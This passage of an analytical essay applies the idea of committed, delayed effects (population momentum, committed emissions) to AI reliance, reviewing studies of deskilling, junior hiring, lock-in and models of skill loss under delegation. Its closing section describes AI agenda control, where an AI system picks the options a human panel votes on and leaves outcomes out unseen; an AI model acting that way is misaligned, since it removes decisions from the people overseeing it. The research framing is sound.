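M is the eventual population divided by the present one, b is the birth rate, e₀ is life expectancy, r is the growth rate, and μ is the average age of mothers at childbirth. R is the number of daughters who replace each woman at the old birth and death rates.

Suppose a population of one million has 30,000 births and 10,000 deaths a year, so b is 0.03 and r is 0.02. Life expectancy is 60, mothers are 28 on average, and R is 1.75. When fertility falls, births drop at once to 30,000 / 1.75, or about 17,000, still well above the number of deaths. Births then recover to about 23,000 a year as larger groups of girls grow up. With 23,000 births a year and a life expectancy of 60, the population settles at about 1.38 million, so M is 1.38.

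The overnight fall in fertility is an artificial commitment scenario, much like emissions that drop to zero in a single year. In *On the momentum of pseudostable populations*, Feichtinger, Rau and Novák calculated momentum for fertility that declines gradually at a constant rate. A gradual decline leaves a larger final population than an overnight one, because couples keep having more children than replacement requires in the meantime.

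The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) attributes 79 per cent of the increase in world population up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to momentum from today's youthful age structure. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s.

Momentum can also cause decline. A population that has had few children for a long time keeps shrinking for decades after fertility returns to replacement level, because it has few young women to bear children. An office that has hired hardly any junior staff for ten years is in a similar position, even if it resumes hiring tomorrow.

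### A stock with known ages

Researchers can work out how quickly power plants will close from their start-up dates and an assumed lifetime, whereas for the sea they have to fit a response time to past measurements. The time horizon is also easier to justify, because with a 40-year lifetime the last of the plants running in 2018 closes by 2058. The benefits office has similar data in its personnel records, which show when each assessor will reach retirement age.

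The more important difference is what the scenario assumes people keep doing. If every owner switched off every boiler and engine tonight, committed emissions would be zero. The figure of 658 billion tonnes assumes that owners build nothing new but keep running what they have, so emissions in 2040 depend partly on decisions people will make in 2040. The phrase "no further delegation after 2026" was ambiguous in the same way. By contrast, the sea-level rise caused by carbon dioxide already emitted is committed in the physical sense.

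Populations fall between the two. Everyone who will be over 30 in 2054 is already alive, and only deaths and migration can change how many of them there will be in a given country. How many children they have is still a choice. If couples in the invented population have 1.5 children each instead of two, the total still grows for 50 years, from 700 to 900 in year 25 and 925 in year 50, before falling to about 694 in year 75. Replacement fertility would have added 500 people by year 50, so lower fertility reduces that growth by 275.

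### Whether "committed" only means "expected"

One objection is that a plant's committed emissions are merely the ones we expect, since owners can close it whenever they like. Climate Central invited this objection when it reported on the 2010 study and described the emissions as "virtually guaranteed" to continue until the equipment wore out. For planned plants, the commitment turned out to be weak. Two earlier studies used 2016 data to estimate the future emissions of proposed coal plants at about 150 and 210 billion tonnes. With 2018 data, Tong and colleagues estimated only about 100 billion, because developers had cancelled so many projects.

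The objection to the word is right, but "expected" is also wrong, because nobody expects the world to stop building fossil-fuel equipment overnight. Tong and colleagues write that their constraints "are not intended to be realistic", and Davis, a co-author, told Leahy (2019) that the study was "dead simple", a test of what happens if building stops.

People can check a forecast against what happens. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, reports that he compared 1,000 population forecasts with later counts and found "ample room for improvement". The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier, because fertility fell faster than expected. A commitment figure cannot be tested this way because its condition never comes about, so later events can neither refute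 nor confirm it.

The figure can show what people would have to give up to avoid the outcome. Tong and colleagues valued the equipment. Power and industry equipment accounts for about 519 billion tonnes of the commitment and is worth roughly 5 trillion dollars, so scrapping it would write off about 10 dollars of equipment for each tonne avoided. Transport equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the 22 trillion dollars of total value but only 64 billion tonnes, or some 230 dollars a tonne. These figures understate the full loss because they omit the cost of replacements and the harm to people who lose their jobs.

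The IPCC reached a similar ranking using a different method. The table compares committed emissions with the fossil-fuel emissions that remain in models where the world acts early and strictly enough to limit warming to 1.5°C in 2100. Both are in billions of tonnes.

| Sector | Committed by existing equipment and planned power plants | Remaining in the models until net zero |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 550 | 130 |
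| Industry | 160 | 140 |
| Transport | 64 | 170 |
| Buildings | 74 | 58 |

The second column includes equipment not yet built. In the models, most of the commitment from electricity disappears because alternatives are available, but transport emits far more than its present vehicles are committed to because aircraft, ships and lorries are hard to replace. A large commitment can therefore be fairly cheap to cancel, while a sector with a small one can keep producing emissions as new equipment is built.

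So the reply to the objection succeeds only when the total is reported with the cost of avoiding it. The figure of 658 billion tonnes alone doesn't show whether avoiding those emissions would be easy or ruinous. For the benefits office, part of the cost is simple to work out, since each new assessor needs five years of pay and teaching. It is harder to estimate how quickly the assessors who stay will lose their skill once the AI system does most of the work, because personnel records don't contain that information.

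## Evidence that handing work to AI has delayed effects

Only measurement can show how quickly people lose a skill once an AI system does most of the work. Handing work to AI could slowly change at least four stocks (quantities that build up or run down over time): individual skill, the supply of experts in a profession, staff's understanding of their organisation's work, and the cost of leaving a supplier. Researchers have run trials on individual skill and tracked the supply of experts through payroll records, but they have hardly measured organisational knowledge or the cost of leaving.

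### Doctors examining patients without AI

The best-known field evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors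 had almost 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms, including that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly and the number of advanced ones barely changed.

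One result in the study is hard to explain by lost skill alone. During the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations they did with AI, below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. But busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection in all examinations that winter, with AI making up part of the loss. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

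Doctors in Norway showed no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more went from 28.3 to 26.7 to 27.2 per cent. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

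Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once people stop using AI, in which case it was probably a lapse of attention more than a lost ability, and recovery would be quick. But the Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss. The margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as steep as the Polish one, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

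Even if the whole Polish decline is real, it is not enough to estimate a response time. If skill follows the equation for delayed sea-level rise, a fall of 6 percentage points after three months fits a final loss of 7 points with a response time of about seven weeks. It fits a final loss of 12 points with a response time of a little over four months equally well. After a year, the doctors would have lost 7 points in the first case and 11 in the second. Another measurement at twelve months could have distinguished the two cases, but the study stops at three months.

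### Skills that people never gain

To say that AI has reduced people's skill, a researcher needs to know how well they would have done if they had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the "skilling effect" as how well people decide unaided after a period of AI help, minus how well they would have decided at the same point without ever having had that help. A negative value means deskilling. Randomised trials can estimate this effect because they assign AI help at random.

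Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such trials with 1,222 people. In one, adults solved a series of fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent and the others 74 per cent, and the AI group skipped more problems. This comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few early problems, and weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a proper pretest, the gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

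The loss here is probably a mixture of missed practice and reduced effort, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes and participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly. It was mainly among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways, although they did equally well on the pretest.

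Programmers show a larger gap on material that is new to them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged below 40 per cent on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations averaged 65 per cent or more. Some of these subgroups had only two or three members.

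Other trials found smaller losses, and some found gains. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews many of them, including those by Bastani and colleagues, Barcaui, and Contractor and Reyes. There are also two newer trials. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested adults who diagnosed a problem and wrote up a solution. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that teachers built for their own courses. The table shows how people performed without AI after a period of using it. Some results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.32 SD would lift a student from the middle of a class of 100 past about a dozen others.

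| Trial | Participants | When they worked alone | AI group compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, repeat experiment | 585 adults, fractions | Within minutes | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers, new library | Within minutes | 50% on quiz, against 67% |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students, mathematics | Later exam | 17% lower, but no detectable loss with a tutor that gave only hints |
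| Barcaui | 120 students | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | At once and a week later | 0.27 SD higher, mostly still there after a week |
| *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* | Adults with less education | Within minutes | 0.17 SD higher |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | University classes | Mostly supervised written exams | 0.32 SD higher |

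Much of the variation in these effects seems to depend on how much thinking people do themselves. The same model harmed Bastani's students when it gave them answers and did no detectable harm when it gave them hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that later performance followed the amount of independent reasoning people kept up more closely than the number of times they asked for help. Fan considers this explanation plausible but not yet established, because researchers have randomised the kind of AI people received but not the amount of thinking they did. A commitment scenario for the benefits office therefore needs to specify more than the share of claims the AI system handles, because new assessors who read the system's decisions may learn much less than those who make their own and then see its comments.

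Very few trials follow people for longer than a few weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss or gain. Fan argues that records covering millions of users, such as logs of conversations with AI assistants, show what people do with AI but not what they can do without it. One exception is data from an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After the release of ChatGPT, students there spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. This is consistent with a large-scale loss of learning, but other things also changed in those years. Fan concludes that no existing study supports a claim of loss or gain across whole populations.

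### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

The supply of experts in a profession depends on how many beginners enter it and how long they take to learn. Companies can therefore reduce the supply by hiring fewer beginners, even if no individual loses skill.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records from ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up or take over. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest,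 compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, and hardly at all where they use it to support their own work.

Whether AI caused the gap is in dispute. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and did not keep worsening from 2023 to 2025. Rising interest rates are one possible cause, since ChatGPT's apparent effect is large and highly significant in a calculation that ignores them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap among young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education,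 that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is wider in their data than in national surveys. The two sets of results may be compatible, because statisticians usually assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so a graduate who never gets a first job in an occupation would not raise its unemployment. The fall in junior hiring at these firms looks real, but how much of it AI caused is unknown.

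Other figures suggest that some entry-level jobs no longer produce new experts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports data from the job site Indeed showing that workers with at least ten years' experience sent 30 per cent of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026, the largest share of any group. When an employer fills a junior post with someone who already knows the work, the profession gains no newcomer.

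A hypothetical example shows how a shortage of juniors becomes a shortage of seniors. A profession hires 100 beginners a year, who take ten years to become senior and then work for another 25, so it has 2,500 seniors. In year 0, hiring drops to 80 a year.

| Year | Seniors if hiring stays at 80 | Seniors if hiring returns to 100 in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
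| 15 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| 35 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The number of seniors does not change for ten years, whatever happens to hiring. By the time the first shortfall appears, ten years of it are already committed. Even if hiring recovers in year 5, 100 seniors are missing from year 15 to year 35. The sea-level equation gives the fastest rise at the start, so early measurements at least show that something is happening. In the profession, only a count of beginners gives early warning.

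The calculation assumes that nobody enters the profession late. Some of the missing young workers may enter at 30, and employers can recruit from related occupations or train people faster. Employers may also need fewer seniors if AI takes over senior work too. The 19 per cent gap is the part of the change realised so far. Any later shortage of experts is only implied, and it need not be 19 per cent in 2036.

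### Why employers might stop training

Economists have begun to model how AI could end apprenticeship. Fan cites models by Ide, by Garicano and Rayo, and by Afrouzi and colleagues in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire tacit skill, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. Juniors' routine work also helps pay for their training.

Suppose a junior employee costs an employer 50,000 dollars a year and does routine work worth 40,000. Five years of training then cost the employer 50,000 dollars, which is cheap for an expert. If an AI system can do the same routine work for 5,000 dollars a year, the junior's work is worth only that much, and the training costs 225,000. If half the trainees leave for a competitor as soon as they qualify, each expert who stays has cost 450,000. Every employer would rather hire experts someone else has trained, and if they all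 try this, there will eventually be none to hire.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI system already does the work better than its staff. The firm can keep some workers practising in case the system fails. In the model, when workers can move to other employers, the firm changes both how much practice it provides and who gets it.

Juniors could keep their places by accepting lower pay, as apprentices have often done. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has so far meant fewer jobs rather than lower base pay, so this does not seem to be happening on any scale. AI could also make training more attractive, either because an expert with AI is worth more or because well-designed tools teach people faster, as at the 19 universities. The payroll data fit the models, since employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.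 But they do not test the models directly, because they do not include how much training workers receive.

### Work that nobody on the staff understands

An organisation can keep all its staff and still lose track of how its work is done. If an AI system writes the software that calculates benefits, or the notes that explain each decision, the staff end up with code and records that none of them could explain or fix. The effect would appear when something breaks, or when the last person who understood the older parts leaves.

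The closest measurement is Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which tested developers on ideas they had used in their own code a few minutes earlier. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes in its account of the trial that low scores on finding errors matter most for people who have to check what an AI system has written. But the quiz tested individuals once, on a small exercise, and nobody has published comparable tests of how well a team understands its own systems over several years. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the informed opinions of Janet Rafner, a management researcher who warns that deskilling can erode "the capacity of organizations", and Jacob Sherson, who expects it to be "visible only in hindsight".

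An organisation that keeps the right records should be able to see some of the loss in advance. Suppose that ten people understand a payments program, 15 per cent of them leave each year, and no newcomer learns it because the AI system makes all the changes. After five years, four or five of the ten remain. If the system also rewrites a tenth of the program each year, those who remain recognise only about 59 per cent of it. Together, the two processes leave the organisation with about a quarter of its original understanding. These rates are invented, but a real organisation could find its rate of staff departures in its personnel files and its rate of rewriting in its log of software changes. It would still have to test how much its staff understand.

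### Contracts, data formats and equipment

Supplier lock-in deepens as a user adds data, connected systems and longer contracts. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society, list concentrated market power and path dependence among the conditions that make AI's environmental harms hard to control. They drew on published literature and six interviews, and say the interviews illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is. They do not measure what it costs any user to leave a supplier.

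Yet this is the easiest of the four stocks to calculate, at least in part. If the benefits office's contract has four years to run at 500,000 dollars a year and no way out, the office has committed 2 million dollars, and that sum falls by 500,000 every year. The cost of converting records grows instead. If the office creates 200,000 files a year in the supplier's format, and each costs a dollar to convert, the conversion cost rises by 200,000 dollars a year. When the contract ends, leaving costs only the 800,000 dollars for the files. If the managers renew for four years on the same terms, the cost of leaving rises to 2.8 million. Equipment that works with only one supplier's system wears out with age, much as a power station does.

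These commitments are realised in a legal sense, because the office has already signed. No one has measured how many organisations are in this position or how much leaving would cost them.

### Where a response time can be estimated

The table ranks the four stocks from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Stock | Evidence | Realised or implied | Can anyone estimate a response time? |
|---|---|---|---|
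| Individual skill | Randomised trials, mostly lasting minutes or weeks, and conflicting studies of doctors | Missed learning is realised in several trials, lasting loss of existing skill only implied | Not yet, because almost nobody has measured the same loss at several dates |
| Supply of experts | Payroll records for millions of workers, with a disputed cause | Fewer juniors realised, fewer seniors implied | Yes, from the length of training and workers' ages |
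| Organisational knowledge | One indirect experiment and expert opinion | Implied | Not yet, though staff turnover gives part of it |
| Supplier dependence | General descriptions without measurements | Realised where contracts exist, but nobody has counted them | Yes for contracts and equipment, from their dates |

The evidence is strongest for individual skill, but it gives no response time, and we have no records for calculating how quickly people forget. Supplier dependence has the weakest evidence, but its timing is the most predictable. Training lengths, retirement ages and contract dates are recorded before anyone measures the effects of AI, so we can calculate the delay even where its cause is uncertain.

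*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that could fill part of the gap. Teams that check the same kind of work would receive an AI checking tool in random order until all had it. At any date, some teams would have used the tool for two years, some for one and some not at all, so differences in their unaided performance would show how the loss develops over time. Researchers could then fit a response time to the curve, as they do for glaciers. They could also give randomly chosen teams extra training to test whether it replaces the lost practice.

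Such a study would need many test cases. The proposal measures checking skill by how well people tell faulty work from sound work. A single test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures that score only to within about 0.8, while the decline in the paper's worked example is 0.37 per period. Just reducing the error to the size of one period's decline would take roughly five times as many cases. Small offices would have to pool their results to get that many.

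Even a well-fitted response time would stay accurate only while people's reliance on AI stayed the same. If people delegate more as their skill fades, as Huang and Vishnoi (2026) assume in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, the loss of skill can accelerate.

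## Models of reliance on AI with thresholds

Several researchers have modeled the feedback between fading skill and growing delegation with equations. Huang and Vishnoi's model is closest to the sea-level calculation because one can derive a committed loss of skill directly from it.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

The model follows one person who does many similar tasks, such as an assessor deciding claims. The person's skill at doing them alone is θ (theta), which runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is the best possible performance. The share of tasks the person hands to an AI system is p. The two change at the rates θ′ and p′:

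θ′ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p′ = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn more when they still make many mistakes. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated, p, and with current skill, θ, while Δ sets its strength. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows all change when skill is near 0 or 1 and keeps it within that range.

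The second equation compares the person with the AI system, whose skill is θₐ. Huang and Vishnoi measure poor performance by the square of the shortfall from 1, so lower scores are better. A person with skill 0.6 scores 0.16 and an AI system with skill 0.8 scores 0.04, so the AI system looks better and the person delegates more. If the person does better than the AI system, p falls. The parameter κ sets how quickly habits respond. The model assumes that the person reacts only to present results and ignores how delegation will affect later skill, and much of what follows depends on this assumption.

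### Constant delegation

If the share p never changes, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

final skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Huang and Vishnoi set Δ = 2 by default. Someone who keeps delegating 30 per cent of tasks ends at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. If that person starts at 0.9, the committed loss on the first day is about 0.36, while the realised loss is still zero.

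| Share delegated | Final skill | Committed loss from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.85 |

This scenario resembles constant concentration in climate science because the loss occurs only if the person keeps delegating. If delegation stops, the forgetting term disappears and skill recovers towards 1. Past delegation alone therefore commits the person to no further loss, whereas the sea keeps rising after emissions end.

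For the person who delegates 30 per cent, the equation gives half of the loss after about 3.5 of the model's time units. If the person stops delegating when skill has fallen to 0.54, half of the lost skill returns in about 2.2 units, but getting back to 0.9 takes about 10, because learning slows near mastery. Nobody has worked out whether a unit is a week or a year.

In the sea-level equation, change is fastest at the start. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, an expert with skill 0.99 who delegates 30 per cent loses skill at only about a tenth of the speed of someone at 0.8, so a very good team might notice nothing for a while. It would be unwise to rely on this early lull, because it comes from the factor θ(1 − θ), which Huang and Vishnoi chose for mathematical reasons and do not present as a finding about learning.

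### Delegation that responds to performance

When p follows the second equation, the model has two stable outcomes. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the person delegates everything and has skill 0, which stands for whatever level people drift to without practice.

A saddle point lies between them. It is like the top of a mountain pass, where a ball can rest but a slight push sends it down into one valley or the other. The saddle is at skill θₐ and delegation (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). If the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ = 2, this is skill 0.5 and delegation one third. At this point the person and the AI system are equally good, so the person has no reason to delegate more or less, and learning balances forgetting.

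A boundary through the saddle divides all combinations of skill and delegation into two regions. Two people with skill 0.5, one delegating 30 per cent of tasks and the other 37 per cent, perform equally well at first but start on opposite sides of it. The first learns slightly more than they forget, overtakes the AI system, delegates less and ends with full skill. The second forgets slightly more than they learn, falls behind the AI system, delegates more and ends with no skill. As with an ice sheet between its two thresholds, the outcome depends on the starting state as well as on present conditions.

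The boundary rises with skill, so beginners can cross it with modest delegation. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone with less than perfect skill has some level of delegation beyond which their skill declines.

The low-skill outcome is stable only while the person can delegate. If someone takes the AI system away, skill recovers under the first equation from any level above zero, although going from 0.01 to 0.9 takes about 16 time units. People stay at low skill because the AI system does each day's work better than they can.

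### Why a better AI system enlarges the low-skill region

Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary moves down as AI skill rises, so more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. The effect is easiest to see for a person exactly as skilled as the AI system, who is on the boundary when their share of delegation equals the share at the saddle point.

| Skill of the person and of the AI system | Largest share the person can delegate without sliding |
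|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 3% |

The person at 0.9 who delegates 30 per cent now has three possible outcomes. If delegation stays fixed, their skill falls to 0.54, a committed loss of 0.36. If delegation adapts and the AI's skill is 0.5, they find that they do better alone, stop delegating and reach full skill, so there is no committed loss. If delegation adapts and the AI's skill is 0.9, they are far above the boundary and lose all their skill, a committed loss of 0.9. Any figure for committed skill loss would have to state both the amount of delegation and how it responds.

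AI systems also improve. If θₐ grows over time in the model, the boundary can move past someone who is in the safe region today, even if their behavior doesn't change. A software update can then make that person's committed loss jump from zero to nearly total.

A further theorem explains why this might be hard to notice. Someone who starts out worse than the AI system usually gains from using it at first, but they eventually perform worse than if they had never used it. The gain can last no longer than it would take them to catch up with the AI system by practising alone. From a starting skill of 0.4, that takes about 0.7 time units if the AI skill is 0.5, and about 11 if it is 0.9. The loss can therefore go unnoticed for much longer with a better system.

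That theorem assumes that people who practise can eventually outperform the AI system. If they can't, the user's results may never fall behind, and reliance does harm only when the system is unavailable or wrong. That harm could be large for a benefits office during an outage, but the office's ordinary performance figures would not show it.

An economic model described by MIT gives a related result, with a tipping point, for a community's shared knowledge, which people build through their own efforts to learn. Modestly accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI discourages those efforts so much that the harm outweighs the benefit.

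### How far to trust the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as stylised and say it shows what kinds of outcome are possible but does not make calibrated predictions of how people behave. The default values, including Δ = 2, are not measurements. A committed loss of 0.36 therefore only illustrates the method and cannot yet be applied to real assessors.

They did check whether the two outcomes depend on particular modeling choices. If AI performance varies from task to task, the model reduces exactly to the original with an adjusted AI skill. If people overestimate the AI system, the low-skill region grows, and if they underestimate it, the region shrinks. Two outcomes also appear when they score errors differently, give the person two skills, or let the quality of the AI's work depend on the user's skill. Much of this support comes from simulations, and only the main version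 has a full proof.

The most important variation lets people learn from the AI system's answers, as some did in the trials of AI tutoring. The low outcome then rises from zero to βθₐ / (β + Δ), where β is the strength of this learning. With β = 1 and an AI skill of 0.5, the low outcome is about 0.17. This learning can also pull people who are better than the AI system down towards its level.

Huang and Vishnoi also work out how to estimate the constants from records of repeated tasks. A researcher would need to know, at several dates, the share of tasks each person delegates and the quality of both the AI system's work and the person's unaided work. Unaided quality is difficult to measure because people choose which tasks to keep and may keep the easy ones, so the researcher has to assign some tasks at random to be done without AI. In their made-up example, skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over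 four periods while delegation rises from 20 to 38 per cent. The fitted boundary at skill 0.8 is about 10 per cent delegation, so this learner had already crossed it at the start.

Such data could prove the model wrong. The feedback would not be working as described if people above the fitted boundary did no worse in the long run than people below it, or if early reliance made no difference after controlling for initial skill. If the model is right, a better AI system should also lower the fitted boundary.

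Some remedies change the comparison in the second equation. Suppose a user deducts 0.08 for each delegated task to allow for lost practice. The user then treats an AI system with skill 0.9 as if its skill were 0.7, and the share at the saddle rises from 5 to 18 per cent. Reducing reliance faster after the AI system makes mistakes has a similar effect, as does penalising AI-written work that a teacher detects.

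### Other models with two outcomes

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, models a single user and varies how available the tool is. An untrained user loses competence once availability exceeds about 38 per cent of its maximum, while a well-trained user keeps it until about 87 per cent. Competence then returns only if availability falls to a much lower level than the one at which it was lost, so the model has hysteresis even without the tool improving. The outcome also depends on how much of the tool's working the user can reconstruct. A map shows why a route is good, whereas a satellite navigator only gives instructions. In the model, a sufficiently opaque tool can erode even an expert's competence.

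Krakauer rates the evidence that unused skill decays as strong, based on a pooled analysis of 53 studies, and the evidence for the model's two stable states as indirect, drawn from aviation. Krakauer proposes a test that raises the availability of a tool and then lowers it again for the same people, to see whether their competence returns by the same path.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, give a number for the threshold. In their simulations, human capability stays above 0.8 while AI capability is below 0.8 of expert level. Human capability drops to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 at 0.90. They fit the rate of forgetting to four cases, including the Polish colonoscopy study and an experiment with school students, but each fit sets one constant from one observation. As they acknowledge, any curve with an adjustable constant would pass through a single point. They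 also fit school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation, but much else changed in those schools between 2003 and 2022.

Their claim that dependence is nearly irreversible is weaker than it looks. They estimate that recovery from zero capability takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α, where α is the speed of learning and ε = 0.01 is the small ability to start again from nothing. But this estimate assumes that recovery continues at its initial rate, while in their equation learning speeds up as capability returns. With delegation held at zero, capability reaches half its full level after about 4.6/α, roughly a twentieth of their estimate.

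*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a population instead of one person. People compare results and copy whoever seems to be doing better. Those who work without AI gain skill, those who use it lose skill, and AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. A simple version of the model that uses only the average skill has a very wide loop. If a fully skilled person's work is worth 1, people switch to AI in large numbers when AI-assisted work is worth about 0.92, and switch back only when its value falls to about 0.33.

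The loop becomes much smaller when Frigerio and colleagues give each person their own skill level. In one set of simulations, the switch to AI comes at about 0.96 and the return at about 0.79. People who keep working alone stay skilled, so their results remain good enough for others to copy. With the paper's settings, the loop disappears if people keep the same way of working for more than about four times the half-life of an unused skill. The population may then divide into highly skilled people and dependent ones, a split that an average would hide.

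All of these models have a threshold, but its position and the difficulty of going back vary widely with details that nobody has measured. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), government capacity passes the point of no return in 15 to 20 simulated years, but these figures are for an imagined future government and shouldn't be used for planning.

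### Counting who can decide

People might lose decision-making power as well as skill. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model who has this power in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would end that power.

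Suppose the benefits office has a panel of five people who decide appeals by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for such a body: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

They describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, and the panel can illustrate each.

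- Human disenfranchisement removes people from the decision. If two members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a say. If AI systems take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human, and three contain a single person.
- AI agenda control leaves every vote with people but lets an AI system choose the options they vote on. The panel may never learn which outcomes the system left out.

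Counting seats would reveal the first two changes but not agenda control, which is probably already the most common of the three because it requires only an assistant that drafts a shortlist.

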